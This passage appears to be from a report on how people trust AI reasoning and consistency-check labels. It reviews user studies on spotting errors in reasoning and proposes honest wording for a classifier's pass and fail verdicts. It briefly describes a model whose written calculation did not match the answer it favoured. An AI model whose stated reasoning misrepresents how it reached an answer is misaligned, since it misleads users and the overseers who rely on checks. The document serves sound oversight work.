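In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture, a short description of a situation, and a model's moral verdict with its reasoning. In some cases, they had removed a necessary step from the reasoning, added a contradiction or inserted an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error and rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

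| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

People who missed a planted error gave an average trust rating of 3.12, almost the same as the average for reasoning with no error. People who noticed one gave an average of 1.99. This doesn't prove that missing the error kept their trust up, because people who already trusted the system may have read less carefully.

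Missing steps were the most common flaw in unedited reasoning from six models. When used as checkers, the same models found 30% to 68% of the missing steps and 70% to 94% of the contradictions. A prompt aimed at missing steps found 90% of them but also flagged half of the error-free reasoning. If consistency classifiers have the same weakness, they will be best at finding contradictions, which people often notice anyway, and will pass much of the reasoning with missing steps, where people most need help.

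In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether reasoning helps people judge answers they can't check themselves. They gave 125 high-school graduates eight hard science and maths problems each, along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Each participant saw one of five kinds of explanation.

| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
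|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept more answers, right or wrong. The table supports this only for the one-sided arguments, and only weakly. Full reasoning increased acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points but left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Each group of 25 people made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so differences of 4 or even 7 points could easily be due to chance.

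In the same study, when participants found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers but judged only 55.8% correctly. When they didn't find it helpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. A pass indicates that the reasoning makes sense, so it may also lead people to accept more answers without judging them more accurately.

Palod and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while visible inconsistencies made them rely less on the wrong ones. If software hides every answer that fails the check and shows only the retry, users don't see inconsistencies that might have made them more careful.

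None of these participants saw a consistency verdict, so we can only guess at the effect of a pass label. The nearest evidence comes from *Verified, not generated* (2026), which studied a university course that gave students AI-written study materials marked as verified by an expert. The students' accounts suggest that they relied on the label instead of checking the material themselves, and that they trusted a tutor they knew, not the AI. People may therefore trust a label from unfamiliar software less. The study also warns that a label can keep reassuring people after the checking behind it has become superficial, for instance when a model update changes the output.

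Careful wording may not influence every reader. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports an experiment with chatbots and web search in which people decided whether to check an answer based mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots. Some checked regardless of context, while others trusted by default.

### Wording the verdict

A consistency check still catches important faults. In another model's answers to the MMVU video questions, the ACRE researchers found correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer in 18.4% of cases, and flawed reasoning followed by a right answer in 2.5%. In the larger group, as in the original train example, the reasoning points to the right answer, so someone who notices the mismatch can often recover that answer.

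The check can sometimes expose an answer that didn't come from the reasoning. Li and colleagues describe a physics question on which Llama 3.1 8B favoured the correct option throughout, while its written calculation reached 0.5 metres per second instead of 1.58. If the model then gave the correct option as its answer, a consistency classifier should fail the response.

The wording of a verdict should claim this much and no more.

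| Case | Wording that claims too much | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | "Verified" | "The written reasoning appears to support this answer. We have not checked whether the answer is correct or how the model reached it." |
| Warning | "This answer may be wrong" | "The written reasoning may not support this answer." |
| Fail | "Wrong answer" | "The written reasoning does not appear to support this answer." |
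| Pass, based on a summary | "The reasoning supports this answer" | "A summary of the reasoning appears to support this answer." |
| No reasoning available | Any pass or fail | "We could not check the reasoning." |

Words such as "trustworthy", "sound" and "faithful" are poor descriptions of a pass because they refer to properties that the classifier doesn't measure. A bare score can also mislead, because a user who sees "0.96" next to an answer will probably read it as a 96% chance that the answer is right.

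*Verified, not generated* recommends recording who checked what, and when. For a consistency classifier, the record could give the versions of the classifier and the answering model, and the date and result of the last audit, such as 4 inconsistent answers in a sample of 300 passes. Most users won't read the record, but an operator or regulator can use it to see whether recent checks still support a pass.

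The operator could also show nothing when an answer passes and display only the warnings. In the 10,000-answer example, this would remove 8,175 reassuring labels. Users who know that the software gives warnings could still take the absence of one as approval.

Only a test on people can show whether the label's wording makes them accept more wrong answers. The design that Palod and colleagues used would work well. Half of their answers were wrong, and they measured acceptance of right and wrong answers separately. The new test would have to be much larger, though. Each version of the label would need about 1,560 independent judgements of wrong answers to give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 50% to 55%.
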